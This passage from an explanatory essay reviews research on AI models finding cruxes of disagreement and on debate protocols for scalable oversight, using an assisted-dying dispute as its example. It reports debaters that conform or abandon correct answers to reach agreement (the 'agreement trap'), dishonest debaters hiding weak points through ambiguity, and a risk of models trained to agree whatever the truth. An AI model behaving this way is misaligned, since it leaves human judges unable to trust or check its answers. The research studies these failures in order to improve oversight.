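On a moral question, the same check is possible only when the crux is factual. If good statistics on pressured requests contradicted Ben's view of C and his credence stayed at 0.30 instead of rising to 0.65, then C was never worth 0.17 bits to him. An evaluative crux, such as the claim that helping someone to die is morally different from letting them die, can't be checked this way. The formula still gives a VOI, because Ben can say how confident he is of the claim and what he would think about the law if he gave it up. But no event will settle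 the claim, and only persuasion could change Ben's mind about it.

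## How well AI models find cruxes

Most tests of how well AI models find cruxes use forecasting questions, because later events can show which cruxes mattered. In September 2026, Dai and colleagues published CruxBench, which scores a crux by how far a prediction market moves when its answer becomes known. People in such a market bet on whether an event will happen, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability.

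### Cruxes that move a market

Dai and colleagues took 293 ultimate questions from the platform Polymarket, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency, weather and markets with little trading. One asked whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Each question goes through three steps:

1. A model reads up to ten news articles published before a window of at most 30 days. Without searching the web, it writes one yes-or-no question that should have an answer by the end of the window and bear on the ultimate question.
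2. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches the news for the answer and the time when it became known, and a third model checks the time. When people checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the result 92.6% of the time.
3. The researchers average the market price over the 24 hours before that time and the 24 hours after it. The crux's score is the KL divergence of the later price from the earlier one, or zero if the question was too vague to answer.

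A crux's value of information (VOI) depends on both possible answers, but the market reacts only to the one that arrives, so a single score can't measure VOI. However, VOI is an expected KL divergence, so a model's average score over many questions estimates the average VOI of its cruxes.

| Source of the cruxes | Average score (bits) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
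| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

The random-timing score is what a crux would get if its answer arrived at a random moment in the window. The hindsight score comes from the largest move in each window, chosen afterwards. In a market that starts at 50%, a move to about 55% matches the random-timing score, a move to 57% matches Claude Opus 4.6's average, and a move to 71% matches the hindsight score.

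Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high as random timing but only an eighth as high as hindsight. No model could reach the hindsight score, because some of the largest moves follow events nobody could have foreseen. Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers did not correct for testing eight models.

Scores rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.90 between the scores and an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Eight models are a small sample, but the result suggests that newer models would find better cruxes. Dai and colleagues did not test the newest models because those trained after these markets closed might have the outcomes in their training data.

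They also checked whether the cruxes were useful by having three other models forecast each ultimate question, first without a crux and then with one crux and its answer. Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes reduced the forecasters' Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, although they had scored nearly as well. Many of its high-scoring questions were about announcements and statements of intent, which moved the market but were weaker evidence of what would happen.

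### How wording changes the score

For the Louvre question, Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would publicly identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged by the same date. On 25 October the authorities announced two arrests, and the market's probability that some jewels would be returned rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The formal charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

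Both models had found the same crux in the ordinary sense, which was whether the police were catching the thieves. A judge would learn about as much from either model's question, but Claude scored about sixty times higher because the answer to its question came with the news.

A vague question can also score well if its timing is right. Another market was on whether the pop group NewJeans, which was in a legal dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's question was whether the group or the label would announce talks about restarting group activities. Llama 3.3 70B's question was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. The same announcement settled both questions, and both scored 0.502 bits. But a yes to Llama's question alone would not show whether the group planned to return or to break up.

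Small differences in wording should matter when they change a crux's answer. Among pairs of very similarly worded cruxes that each included a numerical threshold, 84% used different thresholds and 24% had different answers. Ana and Ben's claim about pressured requests, for example, might be true with a threshold of one request in fifty but false with a threshold of one in twenty.

A debater rewarded by CruxBench's method would therefore learn partly to find what a question depends on and partly to predict when news will arrive. Predicting news is no use in a moral dispute, such as whether the state may help someone to die, because no announcement will settle it.

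### Asking a model what its answer depends on

A simpler way to get a crux from a debater is to ask for one. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, published in October 2026, Reber and colleagues tested whether models can predict what their conclusions will depend on. They count a question as a crux only if a model answers it differently in separate attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model forecasts several times whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. If its attempts differ on how much a rival's recent bankruptcy matters, that question is a crux. The definition excludes anything the model assumes in every attempt, such as that the airline is short of cash, even if the forecast would be quite different without that assumption.

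The researchers compared three ways of finding these cruxes: asking a model to name them before it made any forecast, extracting them from the reasoning in one finished forecast, and making many forecasts, then looking for factual questions on which each pair of forecasts took different sides. The third method takes the most computation, and they used it as the standard for judging the other two.

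They applied all three to 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts per game, and to 15 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts each. To compare two methods, they took a list of up to 25 cruxes from each, grouped the cruxes that the same evidence would settle, and calculated the share of groups containing cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and recalculated the share to get a permutation baseline. The comparison needs this baseline because many cruxes end up alone in a group, and a group of one can't contain cruxes from both lists, however good the prediction is.

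For the basketball games, 13.4% of groups contained both cruxes named in advance and cruxes found by comparing forecasts, against a baseline of 39.2% for shuffled lists. For Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The baseline shows how much two lists would overlap if they were drawn from the same pool. The results were far below it, which means that the models' forecasts disagreed about different things than the models had expected, but not that the models would have done better by guessing.

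Reading one finished forecast worked better. The overlap was 18.8% for basketball, against a baseline of 25.1%, and 48.5% for Metaculus, against a baseline of 44.0%. But in basketball, a single forecast revealed only 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing all nine. The models were also at most marginally better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than of another model's.

The cruxes the models failed to predict may not have been important. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but comparing its forecasts produced the question of whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Each forecast used only one of three scouting reports on each team, so two forecasts could differ over such a detail because they used different reports. Reber and colleagues gave every crux equal weight and acknowledge that they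 cannot tell which missed cruxes would have changed a forecast.

Some of the gap also came from how the researchers asked for cruxes. When they asked for more specific ones for the basketball games, the gap shrank from 24.7 percentage points to 16.4. The models naming cruxes for basketball were fairly small, and the model naming them for Metaculus questions had not seen the search results that the forecasts would use. A stronger and better-informed debater might do better, but the gap appeared in all four model families tested.

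A judge should therefore not assume that a debater knows what its own argument depends on, even if the debater is trying to be honest. Developers could run the debater many times and check which claims change along with its conclusion, but this would reveal the model's cruxes, and the judge needs to know the cruxes of people like Ana and Ben. If a model assumes in every attempt that a competent adult may choose to die, comparing its attempts will never identify this assumption as a crux. Ana and Ben disagree about whether the state should help someone act on such a choice, and a debater that took the answer for granted could easily miss their disagreement.

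### Naming moral considerations

Researchers can't check answers to moral questions against market prices, so they have to test moral reasoning in other ways. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts in moral philosophy what a good answer to a dilemma should contain. The benchmark's 1,000 scenarios range from whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario, and weighted each by importance. Some criteria describe mistakes, and a model loses credit for making them.

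Another model, GPT-oss-120b, checked which criteria were met in the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering. On average, they satisfied the following shares:

| What the criteria ask for | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant moral considerations | 52.7% |
| Explaining the available options and their consequences | 50.1% |
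| Explaining how the considerations bear on one another | 47.9% |

These averages come from the results for individual models. The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures, but harmlessness still scores highest and relating the considerations to one another still scores lowest.

MoReBench scores barely correlated with scores in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, or with users' preferences. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models have to write out more of their reasoning and so meet more of the criteria. If so, the score partly measures how much a model writes.

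In one of their checks, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about each of 30 scenarios. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. The criteria therefore seem to measure the quality of an argument without favouring a side, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward moral reasoning rather than a particular conclusion.

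In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply that the benchmark underestimates the models. They graded 13 models, most of them newer, which scored between 63 and 75 out of 100. They then had GPT-5.4 rewrite, in more general terms, any criteria that were tied too closely to one line of argument, contrary to the benchmark's own instructions. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the scores to between 84 and 92. More general criteria are bound to be easier to meet, and GPT-5.4 was one of the models being graded, so the new scores may be too generous.

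Zhu and Lazar also gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for a scenario. Lists from three leading models included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, along with many the philosophers had left out, such as reminders to distinguish facts from assumptions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did about as well, including 86%. On CruxBench, however, a model of the same name and size could not be distinguished from random timing. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but even weak models seem able to list what might matter, while choosing what matters most appears to be harder.

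In Ana and Ben's dispute, for example, a good list of considerations about assisted dying would include the patient's suffering, the right to choose, pressure from relatives, how long a wish to die lasts, the role of doctors, and how reliably doctors can tell that an illness is incurable. A debater who mentioned them all would score well on MoReBench. But Ana and Ben agree that suffering matters and agree about how reliable doctors' predictions are, so neither explains their disagreement. The judge needs to know that they disagree about pressured requests and about whether a state should help to end a life that could last for decades. Leaving out the other considerations would lower the debater's score on MoReBench.

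MoReBench's criteria are also specific to a scenario, not to the people who disagree about it, so the same list would apply to a dispute between Ana and Dora even though pressured requests are not a crux for Dora. Finding a crux requires knowing what particular people believe and how their beliefs fit together.

Models may misidentify a crux even when they agree with people about what is right. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the moral grounds that models and human annotators gave for their judgments. Both mentioned harm most often when judging everyday behaviour. But models tended to describe ordinary wrongdoing as disrespect or overstepping a boundary, while people more often mentioned trust, truthfulness and keeping promises. A debater with this habit might attribute Dora's view that doctors must never kill to a concern about harm, when it actually rests on a commitment doctors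 make to their patients.

Researchers can also test models on questions without an answer key by asking them to judge individual arguments. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a dataset of 560 texts, each defending a position on a conceptual question, with 1,461 arguments against them. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and others independently rated some of them. On the arguments that more than one person rated, people agreed with one another more than models agreed with them. Judging objections is closer to finding cruxes than listing considerations is, because a strong objection usually attacks something the position depends on. But this tests what would undermine a written position, and a person who holds that position might have other reasons for it.

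### Disputes between particular people

A few projects have used models to find what divides particular people. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong and colleagues analysed podcast interviews about AI, including one dispute that is mostly about values. Eugenia Kuyda thinks conversational AI can relieve loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the reductions in loneliness that she reports, but he thinks real human contact is better. In the models' analysis, the two disagree about whether feeling understood by a machine is as valuable as being understood by a person.

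That sounds right, and it would help someone trying to understand the dispute. But the models worked from separate interviews with Kuyda and Huberman, and nobody asked either of them whether a different answer would change their mind. The models decided which disagreement was fundamental by assessing whether each one would disappear if another were resolved. This tests how the stated arguments fit together, and the researchers say people's private reasons may differ from their stated ones.

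Talk to the City, a tool for summarising what large groups think, uses a simpler method. According to *Finding cruxes in T3C*, a progress report on the tool, a language model reads what speakers have said about a topic, writes "crux claims" and works out who would agree with each. Users can then sort the claims by how evenly they divide the speakers. This method finds claims that people disagree about, but disagreement is only the first of Sabien's conditions for a double crux. Speakers might divide evenly over a claim even if nobody's view of the ultimate question depends on it.

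*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models helped two groups of psychologists test a dispute they had argued in a journal. The dispute was about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. The models extracted each side's claims, organised them to show the central disagreements, and drafted experiments to test them. The psychologists refined these drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. People did overestimate more when the group was a minority in their own community, and after seeing the results the two sides became closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses.

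This is the best example so far of an AI-assisted search for a crux that gave both sides something they could act on. It does not show how much the AI contributed, because Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one without AI help, and the psychologists changed the designs before using them. The two sides also converged after seeing new data. Models could perhaps help Ana and Ben in the same way by designing a study of pressured requests, but no experiment would settle the evaluative part of their dispute.

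Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI models can find the crux of a moral dispute between real people. Researchers could run one without an answer key. They could recruit pairs like Ana and Ben, have a model read each person's reasons and name a crux, and then ask both people what they would think of the law if the crux were true and if it were false. They could repeat this with a crux chosen by a human mediator and with a claim picked at random from what the pair had said. The random claim would be an important comparison because people who care about a subject may say that almost any serious point would affect their view.

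## Debate protocols built around the crux

A debater may hide the crux of a dispute from the judge if revealing it would lose the debate. One remedy is a protocol in which the two debaters look for the source of their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests such a protocol, which borrows from human mediation and double crux. Unlike ordinary debaters, the two models are allowed to change their positions.

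### Disagreement Resolution, step by step

1. Two models answer the same multiple-choice question separately and give their reasons. The exchange goes ahead only if they disagree.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every conflict between the two arguments, and says which side has the stronger case on each.
3. Each model rates its confidence as low, medium or high, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
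4. If the models now agree, they stop. Otherwise they repeat the second and third steps, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker model acts as the judge and gives a verdict. It may overrule an agreement.

In one worked example, the models must make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and say which intermediate result is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, although its calculation, 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, leaves out a 7 and never produces a 6. In the first turn each model persuaded the other, so they swapped answers and still disagreed. In the second turn they swapped back. In the third, Claude listed as a conflict whether a solution must use all four numbers, and pointed out that GPT-4o's did not. Claude kept 3/7, and GPT-4o switched to it. GPT-4o changed its answer in all three turns and reported high confidence each time.

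Whether a solution must use all four numbers is a good crux, because the dispute depends on it and anyone can check it against the rules. But cruxes play a smaller role in the protocol than its description suggests. According to the description, each model forms a crux in every turn. The researchers actually asked each model to list all the conflicts, and never asked which of them would change its mind. The judge's prompt includes the two final answers and the reasoning behind each, but not the lists of conflicts, so the judge may never see the cruxes the models used to reach an answer.

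### How much the judges gained

The researchers collected 620 questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three tests of expert-level science and reasoning. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. For comparison, the same pairs also argued in two other formats. In ordinary debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. As independent advisers, each argued for five turns without seeing the other's work.

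| Who gave the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model of the pair, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, test and judge, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. But debate was a weak baseline. One of the two debaters was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, slightly more than the judges scored after reading the debates. The gain over independent advice was only five points, all of it from the second pair. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better when the models advised them without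 exchanging messages.

Always taking the stronger model's first answer, without using the judge, would have been right 64.6% of the time, but that requires knowing which model is stronger. In a fairer comparison, the researchers dropped questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that following either one would score about 50%. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, and its accuracy averaged about 59%. The discussion therefore helped the models find the truth, but not in every case. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude led the judges to the right answer only about 35% of the time, well below a coin toss.

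### The agreement trap

GPT-4o and Claude ended in agreement in 365 of 367 cases, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 in 242 of 252. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it accepted the agreed answer in all but two of those 607 cases. A simplified version of the researchers' analysis shows what this means for accuracy. Let T be the share of exchanges that end with both models right, A the share that end with both wrong, and D the share in which they still disagree. Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right side when they disagree. If the judge always accepts an agreement, then

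accuracy ≈ T + qD.

In a debate, neither debater can concede, so D is 1 and accuracy equals q, which is about one half for a very weak judge. In Disagreement Resolution, D is close to zero, so accuracy is close to T and the judge's ability hardly matters. The researchers count this as an advantage because the method works with judges who could never follow the arguments. But it also means the judge is hardly supervising anything, since the two models settle the question and the judge approves their answer.

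The researchers call the remaining share, A, the agreement trap. Since one model started with the right answer, the models can fall into the trap only if that model abandons that answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude fell into it in about six cases out of ten. GPT-4o switched especially often, adopting the other model's answer in 86% of its turns, whether or not that answer was right.

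The models' stated confidence did little to separate their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers converted "high", "medium" and "low" into 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then squared the distance from 1 when the answer was right and from 0 when it was wrong, so lower scores are better. The models scored around 0.1 when right and 0.5 when wrong. The researchers concluded that well-calibrated models, whose confidence matches their accuracy, do better at finding the truth, but a model that said "high" every time would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was nearly as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers.

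Stronger judges did worse with Disagreement Resolution than with ordinary debate. For GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the judges on each test by how well they did alone. The weakest did 6.3 points better with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Judges who can follow an argument seem to learn from watching the two sides attack each other, and they lose that benefit when the sides settle the matter first. People judging a moral dispute may well belong with the stronger judges, since they can often follow an argument about assisted dying as well as a model can. In Carro and colleagues' experiment on little-known technologies, human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after reading an ordinary AI debate, but Disagreement Resolution has so far been tested only with AI judges.

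The researchers also only instructed the models to seek the truth, and never trained or rewarded them for doing so. They assumed that the models would follow these instructions and reason reliably. Accuracy on 126 GPQA questions stayed between 67% and 68% whether they told one model to flatter its partner, told it to resist agreement, or gave it neither instruction. Training could have a much larger effect. Two models rewarded for reaching agreement might learn to agree whatever the truth was. Kenton and colleagues used debate in training and found that it reduced reward hacking, but Disagreement Resolution left training to future work.

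### Whether to narrow a debate to one claim

Researchers had already disagreed about how much a debate should focus on a single point. In 2019, a team at OpenAI studied debates between people about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak part of their argument. Even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right.

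The team then had both debaters break their answers into smaller claims and object to each other's claims. They took one disputed claim into the next round and repeated the process until the judge had only a very narrow point to decide. But this made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. For example, a debater who falsely says there are five primes up to 10 can claim that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each claim is defensible alone, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

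The team's remedy was to let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent that has not seen the later turns of the debate. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second claim is false. If it says that both ranges include 5, the two claims no longer add up to five primes. A debater arguing against assisted dying could use "pressure" ambiguously in a similar way, taking it broadly to show that pressured requests would be common and narrowly, as urging by relatives, to show that they are wrong.

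Cross-examination does not help a debater who cannot tell which of the opponent's claims is faulty. An honest debater may know that a long and confusing argument fails somewhere but not know where. If the debater challenges the wrong claim, the judge decides the debate on a point where the dishonest side is right.

Anthropic took the opposite approach in 2023. Its debates had no required structure, and the judge considered the whole argument instead of a single crux. This was meant to make debates less brittle, but some questions would take an enormous amount of work to settle, and others might be impossible. Debaters would learn what convinced the judge, while the judge trained on questions with known answers and learned which ways of arguing to trust. If neither side made a clear case, the judge could leave the debate undecided.

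Ethical questions have no known answers to train the judge on. But Anthropic's worry about brittleness applies to someone like Dora, who has three reasons for opposing assisted dying, each sufficient on its own. A judge told to focus on one of them would misunderstand her position even if the debaters argued that point perfectly. Being able to leave a question undecided is also valuable when the two sides have different values.

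### Objections that a judge can check

A critic who raises a good objection may still fail to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests this with coding and logic problems. One model wrote a solution, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score with three of the five combinations of models and made no significant difference with the other two. The gains were 14 to 16 points out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, although one fell to seven points with a simpler prompt.

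Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In one failed combination, reading the critic's objections seems to have replaced the judge's own checking. The judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in no more than 31% with one.

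*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of all its branches. Without a critic, the judge ran the supplied examples and passed the program. The critic pointed out that the program accepted three nodes with a total of 3, which is impossible because the total for *n* nodes is at least 2*n* − 1. The judge confirmed this and rejected the program. In the second case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge wrongly believed the program had a special rule for zero and passed it.

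With the three successful combinations, removing every exchange after the critic's first message left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged. This suggests that a debate can present a crux quickly and then stop, though later exchanges may still be useful in training.

The paper recommends training critics to offer falsifiable checks, such as a small counterexample, and to state which premise, if wrong, would change the verdict. The second recommendation is close to asking for a crux. The paper leaves open whether any of this works on tasks where no program can confirm the answer.

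A judge can check some claims in a moral dispute this way. When a debater says that Ben would support legalisation if it did not increase pressured requests, the judge can ask Ben whether this is true.

### How agreement can hide a moral crux

Suppose one AI debater argues for Ana's position and another for Ben's, under the original rules of Disagreement Resolution. In the second turn, Ben's debater says it finds the argument from personal choice stronger and adopts Ana's answer. The exchange stops, and the judge reads two well-reasoned statements in favour of legalisation. The real Ben still thinks that a state should not help end a life that could last for decades. The judge never hears this objection and has no answer key that might reveal the problem.

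Models change their answers too easily for agreement to show that they have resolved anything. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice questions and studied those on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing anything new, a copy changed its answer 37% of the time. Of the copies that kept their answers, 29% switched to another copy's answer when shown the others' answers without any reasons. Some copies switched only after reading the others' reasoning, and slightly more of these went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The majority vote was equally accurate whether the copies had read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone.

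When models debate moral questions, the values they appeal to can change along with their verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used the 1,000 dilemmas that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs until they agreed or completed four rounds. When both models answered at once, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of dilemmas, while the others changed theirs in 28% to 41%. But when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, it usually went along with Claude's verdict. Nearly 90% of those debates ended in the first round, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

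Another model labelled the values that each explanation relied on, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between two models' values grew by 30% to 60% when they began by disagreeing and later agreed, but by only 6% to 17% when they never agreed. After giving way to GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini often adopted its emphasis on personal liberty. This may be real persuasion, since the researchers had told the models not to change their verdicts just to reach a consensus. But a judge who read only the last round would see two models that agreed on the verdict and largely on the reasons, with little sign of the values that had first divided them.

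Discussion can also push a whole group in one direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that, after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models were more willing than a single copy to approve of breaking a moral norm for a better outcome. If Ben's debater gave up his objection in such a discussion, the judge could not tell whether a good argument had refuted the objection or the debater had dropped it without one.

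### A version for Ana and Ben

A protocol for moral disputes should therefore aim at an agreed description of the disagreement, and let the disagreement itself stand. The steps of Disagreement Resolution could change as follows:

1. Before reading anything from the other side, each debater writes down its person's view of the law, the reasons for it, and the claims most likely to change it. The judge keeps this record.
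2. The debaters compare their lists and replace any word that they use in different senses.
3. For each candidate crux, each debater says what its person would think of the law if the claim were true and if it were false. The other debater can challenge this by proposing a check, such as a question for Ana or Ben.
4. A debater can correct its description of its person's view but cannot abandon the view. Only Ana or Ben can do that, after hearing the argument that is supposed to change their mind.
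5. The debaters stop when each accepts the other's description and neither can name another claim that would explain the remaining difference. If they run out of turns first, they report what they still dispute.

The fourth step removes the easiest route into the agreement trap. Ben's debater is there to explain what Ben thinks, and its own change of mind is no evidence about him. The step would be a mistake in a debate about a science question, where a model that sees its error should say so. The judge can also use the record from the first step to check whether a reason has disappeared during the debate, and ask why.

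Nobody has tested this version, but on the figures already given for Ana and Ben it should produce a record like this:

| Claim | Kind | Ana | Ben | What could change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legalisation materially increases pressured requests | Empirical | Doubts it, but would oppose the law if it were true | Believes it, but would support the law if it were false | Statistics from countries with such a law |
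| Most wishes to die would fade after a year of good care | Empirical | Doubts it, but would oppose the law if it were true | Thinks it likely, but it hardly affects his view | Studies that follow patients over time |
| The state may help to end a life that could last for decades, if the person freely wants to die | Evaluative | Accepts it | Rejects it | Arguments and comparisons with other cases |

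For the empirical claims, the judge can learn from the record what evidence to look for. For the evaluative one, the debaters should put the question in words that both Ana and Ben accept, give the best reason for each answer, and add a case that makes each answer harder to hold. Ben's case could be the patient who wants to refuse a ventilator, and Ana's could be a healthy adult who has freely wanted to die for years. If the choice belongs to the person, Ana has to explain why the law should cover only people who are ill.

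## Testing whether the judge understands the dispute better

To reward debaters for improving the judge's understanding, we need evidence about the judge. The record of Ana and Ben's dispute describes what the debaters found, but a judge could read all of it and learn nothing. The verdict isn't enough either, because a judge who supports legalisation before and after the debate may have learned a lot or nothing. Before and after the debate, we would have to give the judge tasks that are hard to do without understanding the dispute, and reward the debaters for the improvement. Choosing those tasks requires an account of what understanding is.

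### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills has developed such an account for moral questions. Let *p* be a moral claim, such as that eating meat is wrong, and let *q* be the reason why it is true, such as that modern farming is cruel. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, holds that someone who understands why *p* judges that *p* is true and that *q* is the reason, and can also do six things:

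1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in their own words;
3. conclude that *p*, or that *p* is probably true, from *q*;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case from a similar reason;
5. give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case when told the conclusion.

In one of Hills's examples, Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Suppose Mary is right and Eleanor believes her. Hills accepts that Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, and even knows why. But Eleanor would not know what to say about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions. Hills concludes that people can't usually acquire moral understanding just by being told. They have to develop the abilities it requires through practice, much as they learn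 to swim.

A debater can easily leave a judge in Eleanor's position. The judge may be able to repeat that Ben is worried about pressure but have no idea what he would think about a patient with no relatives.

Hills also treats understanding as factive, which means that nobody can understand why eating meat is wrong unless it is wrong. This is awkward for a reward, because anyone who certified that a judge understood why assisted dying should be illegal would first have to decide that it should be. The solution is to require the judge to understand why Ben opposes the law instead. Let *p* be the claim that Ben opposes the law, and *q* his reasons. It is true that Ben opposes the law for those reasons, even if he is wrong about the law. The fourth ability is then to predict what Ben would think about a similar case.

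This change has a drawback. Hills values moral understanding because it helps people make true moral judgements in new situations and do the right thing for the right reasons. A judge could explain Ben's position perfectly without knowing whether Ben is right, just as a historian can explain why an inquisitor thought heretics should burn. But we can test this kind of understanding without knowing the right answer to the moral question.

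### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills is wrong to separate moral understanding from moral knowledge. On her view, someone understands why eating meat is wrong if they know enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context. Mary and Eleanor both have knowledge, but Mary has more. She can tell apart many ways farming might be cruel, such as filthy stalls, early separation from the young and a terrifying death, and she knows which of them occur. Eleanor knows only that the animals suffer somehow.

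Hills's main argument for separating understanding why from knowing why involves a school that receives a batch of very inaccurate history textbooks. One pupil happens to get the only accurate copy, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil doesn't *know* why Stalin was evil, because the belief is true only by luck, but does *understand* why. Sliwa replies that good reasoning and a true belief are not enough for understanding. Suppose someone sees an apple-shaped box and concludes that there is a red apple in front of her. If the box happens to contain a real apple, her belief is true, but she hasn't seen the apple. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say that someone understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why.

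Sliwa also explains why Eleanor learns so little from Mary, while still holding that people can learn by being told. When a doctor says that a friend died of small cell lung cancer, another doctor can rule out the other types of lung cancer. Someone with no medical training can rule out only broader possibilities, such as a heart attack or a car crash. The two listeners therefore learn different amounts from the same sentence. But Eleanor could come to understand why eating meat is wrong through many conversations with Mary, if Mary told her enough.

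If Sliwa is right, a debater can give the judge understanding with a full enough explanation that fits what the judge already knows. If Hills is right, the judge also needs practice, so debaters should ask the judge to work through cases. The same tests would work for both accounts, since Hills and Sliwa agree that someone who understands more can usually answer more questions.

They disagree about what it means to fail such a test. Sliwa describes Julie, who is kind and honest and reliably does the right thing because she notices what matters. When asked to explain herself, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa thinks Julie has deep moral understanding, and that being able to give a good explanation is evidence of understanding but not the understanding itself. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* points out that on Sliwa's view even a gut feeling that something is wrong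 can count as understanding. Julie would do badly on a test made up only of essay questions, so the test should also include questions she could answer without giving reasons.

Any written test would probably miss some kinds of understanding. Sliwa quotes George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma, where Orwell saw the condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle and realised for the first time what it means to kill a healthy, conscious person. A judge who had a similar realisation about severe illness might not score higher on questions about Ana and Ben.

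### Four kinds of question

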